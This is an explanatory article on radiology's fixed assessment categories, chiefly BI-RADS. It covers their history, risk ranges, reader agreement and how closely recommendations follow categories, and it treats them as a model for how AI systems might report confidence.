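# Fixed assessment categories, as used in radiology, as a model for reporting AI confidence

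## What fixed assessment categories are and why AI might use them

Fixed assessment categories are a short list of standard conclusions, from which a radiologist picks one to sum up an examination. The best-known example is the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which the American College of Radiology (ACR) publishes for mammography and other breast imaging. Most of its categories pair a range of cancer risk with a recommended next step. A finding in category 3, "probably benign", has at most a 2% chance of being cancer, and the usual advice is to image it again in six months.

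AI developers have a similar reporting problem. Suppose a system examines a mammogram and assigns its conclusion a confidence of 0.87, and someone must then decide whether to do a biopsy, wait or do nothing. The system could report the raw probability. It could instead use a phrase from a certainty lexicon, which gives each phrase a stated probability ("consistent with", for example, might mean over 90%). Or it could report an action-linked category, which has both a stated probability range and a recommended step.

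*U-Lens* (2026) lists numbers, graphics and words among the ways earlier work has shown users AI uncertainty. Words are the most common form in practice, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), and they are usually loose words such as "likely" or "possible", which different people take to mean quite different numbers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) comes closer to a certainty lexicon by matching ranges of model confidence to set hedge phrases, using a meta-analysis of the numbers people attach to 35 common expressions.

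*BreastXAgent* (2026) describes breast imaging software that also uses fixed confidence bands. The software classifies breast density, meaning how much of the breast is dense tissue. It counts a confidence of 0.85 or more as "high", 0.70 to 0.85 as "moderate" and anything lower as "low". High confidence produces a full report, and moderate confidence adds a qualifying phrase. With low confidence, the report contains a disclaimer and leaves out detailed visual interpretation. The bands control how the software words its report, but they lack the distinctive feature of BI-RADS, which is advice about the patient.

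### The BI-RADS categories

The current version is the v2025 manual. On December 2, 2025, Applied Radiation Oncology's *ACR Releases BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025) reported that it had been published. The categories below follow ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025), an appendix to that manual.

| Category | Name | Likelihood of cancer | Recommended step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete: need additional imaging evaluation, or need prior mammograms for comparison | Not applicable | Recall for more imaging, or comparison with earlier examinations |
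| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4 | Suspicious | Above 2%, below 95% | Tissue diagnosis (usually a biopsy) |
| 4A | Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | As for category 4 |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | As for category 4 |
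| 4C | High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | As for category 4 |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | Tissue diagnosis |
| 6 | Known biopsy-proven malignancy | Not applicable | Follow-up with surgeon or oncologist, and definitive local treatment when appropriate |

*How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?* (Kaplan and Aydemir, 2026) reports that categories 0 to 5 have the same definitions and risk ranges as in the 2013 edition. The main changes are small. Category 0 now has two separate wordings, and category 6 no longer mentions surgery as the only definitive treatment.

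The list has more levels of likelihood than actions. A woman with a 3% risk and a woman with a 94% risk both get a recommendation for tissue diagnosis. The boundary that matters most for action is 2%, where the advice changes from monitoring to tissue diagnosis. The ACR has set this decision threshold, the probability at which the best action changes, for everybody instead of leaving it to each reader of each report.

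Category 0 has an action but no probability. A radiologist who sees something unclear on a screening mammogram assigns category 0, the clinic calls the woman back, and the radiologist gives a final category after the extra images. Category 3 is only available after the full diagnostic workup. A bare probability has no good equivalent of category 0. An AI score of 0.5 could come from a clear image with evenly balanced signs or from a blurred image that should be retaken, and a reader couldn't tell which from the number alone.

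Readers also need to know whether the 0.87 is the probability of cancer or the probability that the system has picked the right label. Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.87 to category 3 and 0.13 to category 4B, and cancer turns up in 1% of category 3 findings and 30% of category 4B findings. The patient's risk is then 0.87 × 1% + 0.13 × 30%, or about 4.8%. This is more than twice the ceiling for category 3, even though category 3 is by far the most likely label.

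*Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) argues for similar reasons that medical AI should not report only its most likely label. It also rejects looking up 4.8% in the table and calling the finding 4A. A BI-RADS category is a radiologist's assessment of images after a set workup. A risk estimate from another source doesn't become a BI-RADS category just because it falls within that category's range. So an AI developer who wants categories linked to actions can't simply borrow the ACR's cut-offs.

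### Why radiologists adopted them

By the late 1980s, mammography reports varied between institutions and were often vague. *The ACR BI-RADS® Experience* (Burnside, Sickles and colleagues, 2009) recounts that the American Medical Association complained of unintelligible descriptions and ambiguous recommendations. It was often impossible to classify a report as positive or negative, according to *How to improve your breast cancer program*, and this made it hard for a practice to check its results against patients' outcomes.

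The ACR formed its BI-RADS committee in 1988, and the first document appeared in 1992, though some histories, including *Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS®)* (Merjane, Perin and colleagues, 2024), date the initial version to 1993. The committee wanted mammography to be "decision oriented". A radiologist would end each report by choosing one category from the list, each with a matching recommendation.

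Practical choices about treatment shaped some of the categories from the start, and the committee did not begin by dividing up a probability scale. Category 3 rests on research, including a series of 3,184 consecutive cases, showing that follow-up was a safe alternative to biopsy for a well-defined group of findings. Burnside and colleagues write that representatives of the American College of Surgeons asked for category 5 so that women in areas without image-guided biopsy could go straight to surgery, with diagnosis and treatment in one visit to the operating room.

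Not everyone was persuaded. In a 1994 editorial the radiologist K. S. Heilbrunn objected that the trouble with mammography was a lack of expertise and that new terminology would not supply it. Two of the system's developers, Carl D'Orsi and Daniel Kopans, replied that without standard terms there would be no objective data from which anyone could improve. Both points seem right to some degree. A fixed vocabulary does not make a poor reader into a good one, but it does make a poor reader's errors countable. (D'Orsi is also a co-author of the 2009 history, which is warm about the system throughout.)

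US law then made part of the scheme compulsory. Congress passed the Mammography Quality Standards Act in 1992, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote the regulations. The FDA's final rule, *Quality Mammography Standards* (1997), took effect in April 1999. It required every mammography report to contain an overall assessment from a fixed list, or a statement that the assessment was incomplete.

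US law requires a mammography report to include the category's label, but the risk range and the matching recommendation come from the ACR. The original wording, which FDA's *MQSA Alternative Standard #11* reproduces, defines "Probably Benign" as a high probability of being benign, with no percentage. Alternative wording from 2003 added phrases such as "Biopsy should be considered", but only as explanatory text that a radiologist could leave out. The current regulation, as given in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), lists recommendations to the healthcare provider as a separate item in the report. The category number is also optional. According to ACR's *Mammography FAQ* (2024), a report must contain the words of the category, and "4A" may accompany "Suspicious" but may not replace it.

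The case for using fixed categories in AI is easiest to make for language models, because their hedged prose has much the same defect as a mammography report of 1988. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested 19 models on 11 probability expressions and found that "possible" varied most, as it also tends to among people. If a model writes that a fault is "possible" and the fault never appears, nobody can say whether the model was wrong. The case is harder to make for an image classifier, which already produces a number. Categories made radiologists' reports more precise, but replacing a classifier's number with a category loses some precision, so the change needs another benefit to make up for the loss.

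### The parts of the system

In BI-RADS, a radiologist assigns a category only after two or three earlier steps, beginning with describing the finding in defined terms. The margin of a mass counts as "circumscribed" if at least 75% of it is sharply set off from the surrounding tissue, and as "spiculated" if lines radiate from the mass. The developers picked descriptors that had separated benign from malignant findings in studies of radiologists reading images, so the descriptors have some predictive value on their own. Among calcifications (small calcium deposits), for example, Kaplan and Aydemir cite cancer rates of roughly 50 to 70% for the fine linear or branching kind, compared with 7 to 29% for the other suspicious shapes.

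The radiologist uses the descriptors to choose a category, and each category has a corresponding recommendation. Since the fifth edition of BI-RADS, published in 2013, the radiologist may make a recommendation that differs from the one that corresponds to the category.

The remaining part is a regular audit of the categories against later outcomes. A practice records each woman's category, finds out who turned out to have cancer, and compares its figures with national benchmarks. In v2025, the ACR added the outcomes of category 3 findings to the basic audit (ACR, 2025). This closes an odd gap, because the "at most 2%" chance of cancer for category 3 is one of the most consequential claims in the table.

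### How to measure whether a scale works

Most of the evidence on assessment categories uses a few standard measures. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women, 6 of whom have breast cancer. Its radiologists recall 100 women for more tests, 5 of whom have cancer. They clear the other 900, including one woman whose cancer they miss.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the disease whom the test flags | 5 of 6, or 83% |
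| Specificity | Share of people without the disease whom the test clears | 899 of 994, or 90% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of positive results that turn out to be real disease | 5 of 100, or 5% |
| Recall rate | Share of screened people who are called back for more tests | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |

The ACR's audit has three versions of PPV, each with a different denominator. If radiologists recommend a biopsy for 20 of the 100 recalled women, and 18 have one, including all 5 with cancer, the PPV is 5% for positive screens, 25% for biopsy recommendations and 28% for biopsies performed. PPV also depends on how common the disease is. If 60 of the 1,000 women had cancer instead of 6, radiologists with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a PPV of about 36% for positive screens. Any scale with stated risk ranges depends on prevalence in the same way, so a category's range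 may be accurate in one population but not in another.

Kappa measures how much two readers agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Suppose two radiologists each call 80 of the same 100 examinations benign and 20 suspicious, and they agree on 90. Chance alone would produce agreement on 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, well below the raw agreement of 0.90. A high kappa doesn't show that the readers are right, since both can make the same mistake.

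Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a system gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.87, it is calibrated at that level if 87 of them are correct and overconfident if only 60 are. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) states the condition as P(y = ŷ | p̂) = p̂, where ŷ is the prediction, y the truth and p̂ the confidence. Calibration isn't enough by itself, since a system that gave every woman in the example a risk of 0.6% would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

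Categories can be tested by checking whether the observed rate falls inside the stated range. BI-RADS has done fairly well on this test, with some exceptions. *BI-RADS v2025* (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, 2026) collects studies of breast MRI in which cancer rates were 2.5 to 14.2% for category 4A, 21.4 to 41.2% for 4B and 77.2 to 83.3% for 4C. The 4B and 4C rates fall within their ranges, but the highest 4A rate exceeds that category's 10% limit. Kaplan and Aydemir cite one large series, with a positive predictive value of about 34% for category 4 and 81% for category 5, as support for the ranges. The category 4 figure does support them, but the category 5 figure is well below that category's 95% minimum.

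### Two separate questions

A BI-RADS category conveys a likelihood and recommends an action, and it could do one well and the other badly. Whether categories convey likelihood better than percentages or free wording is therefore a separate question from whether the recommended action helps the person who has to decide.

The likelihood of cancer and the recommended step can each be useful without the other. The subdivisions of category 4 differ in likelihood, but all lead to the same recommendation, a biopsy. Burnside and colleagues describe a use for the subdivisions after the biopsy. A pathologist who finds only benign tissue in a 4C lesion has reason to suspect that the needle missed, and much less reason with a 4A lesion, because cancer was less likely there in the first place. A family doctor who has never learned the risk ranges can still book the biopsy that the report recommends.

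A study that compares BI-RADS reports with bare percentages changes the format and adds advice at the same time, so either could explain a better result. To separate the two effects, researchers would also need to test percentages with a recommendation and categories without one. An AI developer could use any of these four combinations, and a system can report "87%, biopsy recommended" as easily as "category 4C".

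## Whether readers put the same finding in the same category

A BI-RADS category is useful to the next doctor only if it depends more on the image than on who read it. Radiologists can disagree before they choose a category. One may notice a finding that another misses, or they may describe the same finding's margin differently. They may also draw different conclusions from the same description.

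The largest early test of agreement under BI-RADS, from 1998, used 2,616 of the 71,713 examinations in a mobile screening program at the University of California, San Francisco: 1,563 normal ones, 786 abnormal ones without cancer and 267 abnormal ones with cancer. Two radiologists read the films separately and assigned BI-RADS categories. Their agreement on the category, measured by kappa, was lower for women with cancer (0.46) than for women without it (0.56). Agreement on the first step, deciding whether there was any finding to report, was also lower for women with cancer (0.54, compared with 0.62). The radiologists were about twice as likely to agree when the breasts were less dense.

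The researchers then compared BI-RADS with the program's original reporting system and found that sensitivity was lower with BI-RADS but positive predictive value was higher. This could happen if readers had become more reluctant to call an examination abnormal, since they would raise fewer false alarms and miss more cancers even if their skill hadn't changed. The researchers concluded that BI-RADS, which was meant to standardize reports, had neither improved nor worsened accuracy or the variability between readers.

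### From image to description to category

In 2000, Berg, Campassi and Langenberg tried to separate disagreement about what a lesion looks like from disagreement about what to do. Five experienced mammographers, none with specific training in BI-RADS, described and assessed 103 screening mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. Of these cases, 86 also had images from a diagnostic workup. The readers agreed well on the type of lesion (kappa 0.75) but much less on its details. *BI-RADS lexicon for US and mammography* (2006) reported similar figures for five breast radiologists and 94 biopsied lesions.

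| What the readers judged | Kappa in Berg and colleagues | Kappa in *BI-RADS lexicon for US and mammography* |
|---|---|---|
| Mass shape | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Mass margin | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Mass density | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Form of calcifications | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Distribution of calcifications | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Final category | 0.37 | 0.28 |

In both studies, readers agreed less on the final category than on most of the descriptors. BI-RADS defines its descriptors closely, but radiologists still have to weigh them against each other, and they can do that differently. Agreement also varied with the type of image. In the 2006 study, kappa for shape was 0.66 for lesions on ultrasound and 0.48 for masses on mammography.

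Most of the disagreement is in the middle of the scale. *Reader variability in reporting breast imaging according to BI-RADS assessment categories* (Ciatto, Houssami and colleagues, 2006) tested 12 breast radiologists who had little working knowledge of BI-RADS on 50 lesions, 29 of them malignant. Kappa was 0.12 for category 3 and 0.25 for category 4. When the radiologists had to split category 4, kappa was 0.08 for 4A, 0.07 for 4B and 0.10 for 4C, barely better than chance. The finer scale also made them less consistent with themselves. With four categories, nine of the twelve had a kappa above 0.60 between their own two readings, but with six categories only six did. Ciatto and colleagues recommended trying simpler systems built around the clinical decision.

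Disagreement between categories 3 and 4 also matters, because the advice changes from follow-up to biopsy. Berg's team grouped the categories that call for prompt action (0, 4 and 5) and those that do not (1, 2 and 3). All five readers chose the same group for only 47 of the 86 lesions (55%). Unanimity among five people is a demanding standard. If each reader independently chose the majority's side 89% of the time, any two would agree on about 80% of lesions, but all five would agree on only about 56%. Even at that rate, one woman in five would get different advice from a second radiologist. When the readers saw 13 of the cases again two months later, they gave the same advice as before in 47 of 55 interpretations (85%).

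### What a day of training changed

The readers in these early studies often had little training in BI-RADS, so unfamiliarity might explain some of the disagreement. In September 1999 Wendie Berg, lead author of the 2000 study, tested a one-day course on 27 radiologists. According to AuntMinnie's *One-day BI-RADS course improves feature analysis in breast imaging* (2002), the participants assessed 54 quiz cases at the start of the day and again after a lecture. Their overall kappa for the final category rose from 0.31 to 0.45. After the course they recommended biopsy for 88% of malignant lesions, up from 73%, with no significant change for benign lesions.

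The participants seem to have become somewhat better at telling malignant lesions from benign ones. If they had merely become more willing to recommend biopsies, the rate for benign lesions should have risen as well. After the course, agreement with the experts' consensus improved for 65% of the participants, stayed the same for 22% and fell for 13%.

The test was also fairly easy. Participants saw the same cases before and after the lecture, and Berg had chosen them as pure examples of single features, which radiologists can't count on seeing in a clinic. Eleven participants took the quiz again two to three months later. AuntMinnie reports that 82% of them had kept a significant improvement in final assessment, though kappas were lower than on the day of the course.

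Training alone can't eliminate the disagreement, because the three experts who took part, including the BI-RADS developer Carl D'Orsi, also disagreed. Kappa among the three was 0.51 for category 2 and 0.50 for categories 4 and 5 together, but only 0.04 for category 3. The low value for category 3 may partly reflect how rarely the experts used it, since kappa depends on how readers distribute cases across the categories.

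### Why kappa depends on the cases and the number of categories

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but 52 of those agreements were a "yes". With so few dogs failing, chance alone would produce 86% agreement, so kappa was only 0.18. Kowalska and colleagues then changed the data so that the 53 agreements were 27 "yes" and 26 "no". Chance agreement fell to 50% and kappa rose to 0.77, although the number of disagreements stayed the same.

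*Measuring agreement among several raters* notes that kappa tends to be higher when readers use all the categories about equally often. A kappa from ordinary screening, where almost every examination is negative, is therefore not comparable with one from a test set in which a third of the lesions are malignant. Uneven use of the categories is also one reason why *Inter-rater reliability of MRI Neck Imaging Reporting and Data System (NI-RADS)* could find a kappa of only 0.53 alongside 89% agreement on scans after treatment for throat cancer. All the radiologists gave the same grade in 145 of its 218 cases.

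The raw percentage can instead overstate agreement. *BI-RADS application for breast cancer screening in primary healthcare settings* compared handheld and automated ultrasound in 8,994 women. The two methods agreed on whether the result was category 4 or higher for 98.2% of the women, with a kappa of 0.726. Nearly all of that agreement came from the 8,607 women whom both methods placed below category 4. At least one method placed the other 387 women in category 4 or higher, but both did so for only 225 of them, or 58%.

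More categories also give readers more ways to disagree. In *Can we improve the diagnosis of invasion in encapsulated follicular-patterned thyroid tumors?*, 211 participants judged 69 thyroid lesions, choosing from five possible answers. Kappa was 0.20 before a lecture and 0.25 after it. When the researchers merged the same responses into two groups (definite invasion of blood vessels and everything else), kappa rose to 0.33 before the lecture and 0.42 after it.

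Weighted kappa can instead rise as categories are added. It gives partial credit for a near miss, such as 4A against 4B, and the credit depends on the length of the scale. With quadratic weights, a common choice, a one-step disagreement earns 75% credit on a three-category scale and 96% on a six-category scale. Brenner and Kliebsch (1996), in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, showed that quadratically weighted kappa can be expected to rise with the number of categories under a wide range of conditions, while linearly weighted kappa is less sensitive to that number. In a computer simulation reported in *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories*, by Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, reliability rose up to about seven scale points and then levelled off. The choice of statistic can therefore make either a short scale or a long one look somewhat more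 reliable.

The words that researchers attach to kappas are not much help in judging how well readers agree. Quinn, Tryposkiadis and colleagues (2023), in *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, reviewed 79 studies, with a median of 47 patients and four observers. Most of those that interpreted a kappa used a scale running from "poor" to "almost perfect", whose inventors had called its cut-offs arbitrary. Studies with favourable conclusions had kappas from −0.05 to 1.00. Similarly, the 2006 BI-RADS study concluded that agreement with the new terminology was "good", although kappa for the final category was 0.28.

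### How categories can be informative when readers disagree

The biopsy results in that study were a better argument for the categories. The researchers pooled all five radiologists' readings and calculated how often the findings in each category turned out to be cancer.

| Category | Readings | Readings of malignant lesions | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4A | 102 | 6 | 6% |
| 4B | 110 | 17 | 15% |
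| 4C | 91 | 48 | 53% |
| 5 | 78 | 71 | 91% |

The cancer rate rises steeply with the category. The first three rates fall within the current BI-RADS ranges, but category 5 is a few points below its 95% minimum. Readers agree little on which category to assign, so it may seem odd that the scale sorts lesions this well.

In a simplified example, half of a clinic's lesions have a 10% risk of cancer and the other half have a 60% risk. Two radiologists label each lesion "low" or "high", and each is right three times out of four, independently of the other. They agree on 62.5% of lesions, compared with 50% expected by chance, so kappa is 0.25. Yet the labels still carry information about risk, since 47.5% of the lesions that a radiologist calls "high" are cancers, compared with 22.5% of those called "low".

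The noise still narrows the gap between the two rates, which would have been 60% and 10% with perfect labels. For a given lesion, one radiologist also says "high" and the other "low" more than a third of the time. A category's positive predictive value is an average over many readings, so it can be good even when radiologists disagree this often. Similarly, each of an AI system's categories might match the stated risk on average, while a second system with equally good figures puts many of the same images in different categories.

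The table also leaves out readings below category 4. If all five radiologists categorized all 94 lesions, they made 470 readings, of which the table includes 381. The other 89 must then include 8 readings of malignant lesions, or about 9%. This is well above the 2% ceiling for "probably benign", but these lesions had all gone to biopsy, so as a group they were more suspicious than those a radiologist would normally consider for follow-up.

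Node-RADS is a five-point scale for how likely it is that cancer has spread to a lymph node. *Node-RADS* (2025), a meta-analysis of nine studies, found malignancy rates of 4%, 31%, 55%, 89% and 100% from the lowest category to the highest. Only five of the studies had usable figures on agreement between readers, which ranged from fair to substantial.

### Agreement on the category and on the biopsy

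If much of the disagreement is between neighbouring categories with the same advice, readers should agree more on the advice than on the category. *Training Radiologists to Interpret Contrast-enhanced Mammography* (Berg, Bandos and colleagues, 2021) provides a test. Contrast-enhanced mammography adds an injected dye that collects in some tumours. After a 60-minute presentation, 21 breast radiologists assessed 31 findings, choosing from categories 2, 3, 4A, 4B, 4C and 5. The researchers compared their answers with a consensus of three experts.

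The mean kappa for the category was 0.26, and category 3 was again the least reproducible. For the decision to biopsy (categories 4 and 5 versus 2 and 3), the mean kappa with the consensus was 0.54. As in the thyroid study, part of the difference arises because merging six options into two removes many possible disagreements. But the disagreements it removes, such as 4A versus 4C, would not have changed the patient's next step.

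Agreement with the experts' biopsy decisions averaged 0.54 but ranged from −0.06 for one radiologist to 0.87 for another, so some readers followed the experts closely and at least one did no better than chance. Category 3 is the weak spot because it lies right beside the decision threshold. Merging the categories on each side of the threshold doesn't resolve the disagreement when one reader puts a finding in 3 and another puts it in 4A.

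### Rules and judgement

A scale can include a rule for weighing the descriptors, so that readers don't have to do it themselves. Graziano, Lago and colleagues (2025) built one for category 4 masses in *Refining the assessment of BI-RADS 4 lesions on breast magnetic resonance imaging*. The rule assigns 4A, 4B or 4C based on three features: how strongly the normal breast tissue takes up contrast, whether the mass has a smooth margin, and how quickly the mass takes up contrast at first. They compared categories with and without the rule in 95 lesions.

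Agreement rose from 0.292 to 0.473 on the intraclass correlation coefficient, another measure on which 1 is complete agreement. (The article's results table gives the lower figure for the same four radiologists, but its text attributes it to two others.) The readers still differed widely in how they used the scale. The number of lesions each put in category 4A ranged from 8 to 41 without the rule and from 13 to 46 with it. The rule determines the category once the image has been described, so the remaining differences presumably come from how each radiologist described the image.

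Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026), in *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, had less success with rules. They studied 983 CT reports from a hospital in Bangkok, where 40% of the patients had appendicitis. One researcher classified the original conclusions as negative, indeterminate or positive, based on their wording. Two radiologists then reread the indeterminate reports, without looking at the images, and tried to infer how sure the original radiologist had been. They counted a likelihood of appendicitis below 10% as negative and above 90% as positive.

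Finally, the researchers ignored the conclusions and applied a rule to the findings in each report. The rule used the diameter of the appendix, thickening or bright enhancement of its wall, and signs of inflammation in the surrounding fat. It had two middle categories, "possible" and "probable", and the researchers tried it with diameter cut-offs of 6 mm and then 7 mm.

| Method | Share indeterminate | Appendicitis in negative reports | Appendicitis in indeterminate reports | Appendicitis in positive reports |
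|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 15.5% | 0.8% | 35.5% | 95.2% |
| Reread wording | 12.0% | 1.0% | 44.5% | 95.2% |
| Rule, 7 mm | 27.9% | 2.1% | 19.4% (possible), 76.2% (probable) | 90.2% |
| Rule, 6 mm | 46.1% | 0% | 12.5% (possible), 70.0% (probable) | 90.0% |

The rereading moved 33 reports from indeterminate to negative, and only one of those patients had appendicitis. So about a fifth of the apparent uncertainty came from the wording, and the two rereaders removed it fairly consistently (kappa 0.71). But the starting figure depends on the researchers' word list, which counted "likely" as positive and "probable" as indeterminate.

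The rule left far more cases undecided, and its positive category was still less accurate than the radiologists'. Raising the cut-off from 6 mm to 7 mm helped, but as negative reports rose from 201 to 381, the number of appendicitis cases among them rose from none to eight. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues suggest using such rules to support expert judgement, not replace it.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the rule. The original radiologists had seen the images, while the rule used a handful of features taken mostly from the written report, and the researchers counted any feature the report didn't mention as absent. The study also measured agreement with the final diagnosis, not agreement between radiologists on the category, which is what improved in the breast MRI study. A rule that leaves out something a good reader would have used can make readers more consistent but less accurate.

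An AI developer must similarly choose whether a program derives the category from a checklist of features it has detected or from its overall estimate of the risk. The checklist is easier for a radiologist to verify, but the appendicitis results show how much a short checklist can leave out.

### Agreement on other RADS scales

Radiologists have modeled scales for other parts of the body on BI-RADS, and some of these have much higher agreement between readers. O-RADS, for masses in and around the ovaries, bases its categories on features such as the number of chambers in a cyst and the presence of solid parts. *Inter-reader reliability of Ovarian-Adnexal Reporting and Data System US* (Bae, Kim and Kang, 2025) combined 14 studies with 5,139 lesions and found a pooled reliability of 0.83, with individual results from 0.71 to 0.99.

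*Diagnostic performance and interobserver agreement of O-RADS US v2022* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement close to the top of that range. Two sonographers, one with more than ten years' experience and one with four, independently classified 282 lesions, with a weighted kappa of 0.963. The conditions favoured agreement, since both had completed the ACR's online course, they worked from the same stored images, and the researchers had excluded 19 patients whose images were incomplete or poor. All the patients had had surgery, so the sample did not represent everyone who has an ovarian ultrasound.

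For LI-RADS, the equivalent for liver lesions, *Current State of Evidence for Use of MRI in LI‐RADS* cites a pooled kappa of 0.76 from eight studies of contrast ultrasound. Agreement on a single scale can vary a good deal with the part of the body. *Node Reporting and Data System 1.0 (Node-RADS)* lists kappas of 0.48 for lymph nodes in the chest, 0.75 for those near the kidneys and 0.86 for those in the neck. Raw agreement for the neck nodes was 79%. Unweighted kappa can't exceed raw agreement, so the 0.86 is almost certainly a weighted kappa and may not be comparable with the other two.

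Hospitals can disagree when assigning categories in Lung-RADS, the system used for lung cancer screening. Kim, You and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals*, followed 60 patients whom 29 smaller hospitals in South Korea had referred to a specialist centre. Kappa between the smaller hospitals' categories and the centre's was 0.30. The centre put half of the patients in a different category, and for 21 of those 30 the recommended follow-up differed by at least nine months.

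The centre's categories agreed much better (kappa 0.82) with those of a thoracic radiologist who reread the scans without clinical information. This somewhat overstates the agreement between specialists, because the radiologist was one of the three who had divided up the centre's original readings more than six months earlier. Referral also affects the comparison, because smaller hospitals mostly send on patients with suspicious results, so the sample contains many of their false alarms and few of the scans they correctly cleared.

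Kim and colleagues also traced each of the 30 disagreements to its cause. In 11 cases the smaller hospitals and the centre had measured the same nodule differently, in 9 they disagreed about its other characteristics, such as whether it was a harmless scar of old tuberculosis, and in 10 they disagreed about what the lesion was. None arose because they had picked different nodules. Two lesions that the smaller hospitals had read as infections later proved to be cancer, and four that they had read as nodules in the airway were mucus according to the centre. Almost all of these disagreements arose before anyone applied the category table. Fixed cut-offs in an AI system would make that last step perfectly repeatable, but two systems that measured or identified the nodule differently would still disagree.

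AI assistance may increase agreement among human readers. In *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography*, four readers assigned BI-RADS categories to 434 examinations with and without AI software. The intraclass correlation was 0.910 without the software and 0.931 with it. These figures are for the average of the four readers' ratings, which is always more reliable than one reader's rating. The equivalent figures for a single reader are about 0.72 and 0.77. Some of this small gain could come from better reading, and some from the four readers following the same suggestion, which would also make them agree more often when the software was wrong.

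## Whether the recommended action follows the category

A category linked to an action should lead to the same advice for everyone placed in it. For example, a woman whose finding is in category 3 should be told that she needs another image in six months, wherever she is examined.

The action may not match the category because the radiologist recommends something other than the step assigned to it. A mismatch can also arise later, if the doctor orders something else or the patient doesn't come in. Researchers measure the first kind of mismatch with concordance, which is how often the recommendation in a report matches its category. High concordance doesn't show that radiologists read the images correctly, since a report that puts a cancer in category 2 and advises routine screening still counts as concordant.

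### What radiologists recommended in the 1990s

*Concordance of breast imaging reporting and data system assessments and management recommendations* (Taplin, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2002) used data from seven mammography registries in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a US research network. For each of 292,795 women, it compared the first screening assessment in 1997 with the recommendation, which the registries had recorded independently.

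| Assessment | Women | Expected advice | Advice for more imaging instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative or benign | 269,022 | 99.3% (routine screening) | Not given |
| Probably benign | 11,861 | 40.3% (short-interval follow-up) | 36.9% |
| Suspicious | 1,625 | 57.7% (biopsy 48.7%, clinical examination or surgical consultation 9.0%) | 38.7% |
| Highly suggestive of malignancy | 243 | 91.4% (biopsy 73.3%, clinical examination or surgical consultation 18.1%) | 6.6% |

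About 97% of the women in the table got advice that matched their category, but that figure is high because most had normal results, for which the advice is obvious. In the three abnormal categories combined, only 43% got matching advice.

Category 0 is for cases that need more imaging, and it has no likelihood attached. Radiologists who recommended more imaging alongside "probably benign" or "suspicious" may have wanted to record how worried they were before the workup was finished. A radiologist who thought a spot was probably harmless but needed another view had to either leave out one of these judgments or recommend an action that didn't match the category.

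The fifth edition of the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS Atlas* (2013) cites evidence that assigning category 3 straight from a screening examination leads to unnecessary follow-up of lesions that a prompt workup would have shown to be benign, and delays the diagnosis of a small number of cancers.

Unfinished workups do not seem to fully explain the mismatches, because many remained in diagnostic mammography, where the radiologist can usually take the extra views before choosing a category. Geller, Barlow and colleagues (2002), in *Use of the American College of Radiology BI-RADS*, studied 51,673 diagnostic mammograms from 1996 and 1997, all of women with signs or symptoms of breast cancer. In categories 1, 2, 4 and 5, radiologists gave the expected advice 85 to 90% of the time. But for category 3, they recommended short-interval follow-up in only 2,998 of 7,423 cases, or 40%,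 the same rate as in screening.

So unfinished workups may explain much of the trouble with category 4 but not the trouble with category 3. Radiologists seem to have agreed less about what "probably benign" meant the patient should do next. Some may have used the phrase in its ordinary sense, which is compatible with going back to routine screening, coming back in six months or having a biopsy to be sure.

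### Before and after the 1999 rule

*Improving the concordance of mammography assessment and management recommendations* (Geller, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2006) compared reports from before and after April 28, 1999, when the federal rule on assessments took effect. The study used 2,470,151 screening and 194,199 diagnostic mammograms from 1996 to 2001, again from seven registries in the consortium.

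Concordance rose for categories 3, 4 and 5 in both screening and diagnostic mammography. Among women whose screening ended with a final assessment of category 3, the share advised to have short-interval follow-up rose from 51% in 1996 to 76% in 2001. Among those with an initial screening assessment of category 4, the share advised to have more imaging fell from 41% to 15%. For diagnostic mammograms in category 0, concordance rose from 65% before the rule to 81% after it. (The 51% for 1996 does not conflict with Taplin's 40.3% for 1997, since Taplin's team used each woman's first assessment and not her final one.)

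With this many mammograms, the changes are very unlikely to be due to chance. It is much less clear how much the rule contributed to them. The study had no comparison group of similar examinations that the rule did not cover. Kaplan and Aydemir date one revision of BI-RADS to 1998, only a year before the rule, and radiologists were gaining experience with the system throughout the period. The figures for 1996 and 2001 would be the same whether concordance jumped in the spring of 1999 or rose steadily over the six years.

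Since the rule did not require the recommendation to match the assessment, any effect on concordance must have been indirect. For example, radiologists who had to choose a standard category in every report may have made more effort to learn what each one meant. Reporting software that fills in the usual recommendation automatically could also have raised concordance without changing anyone's judgement.

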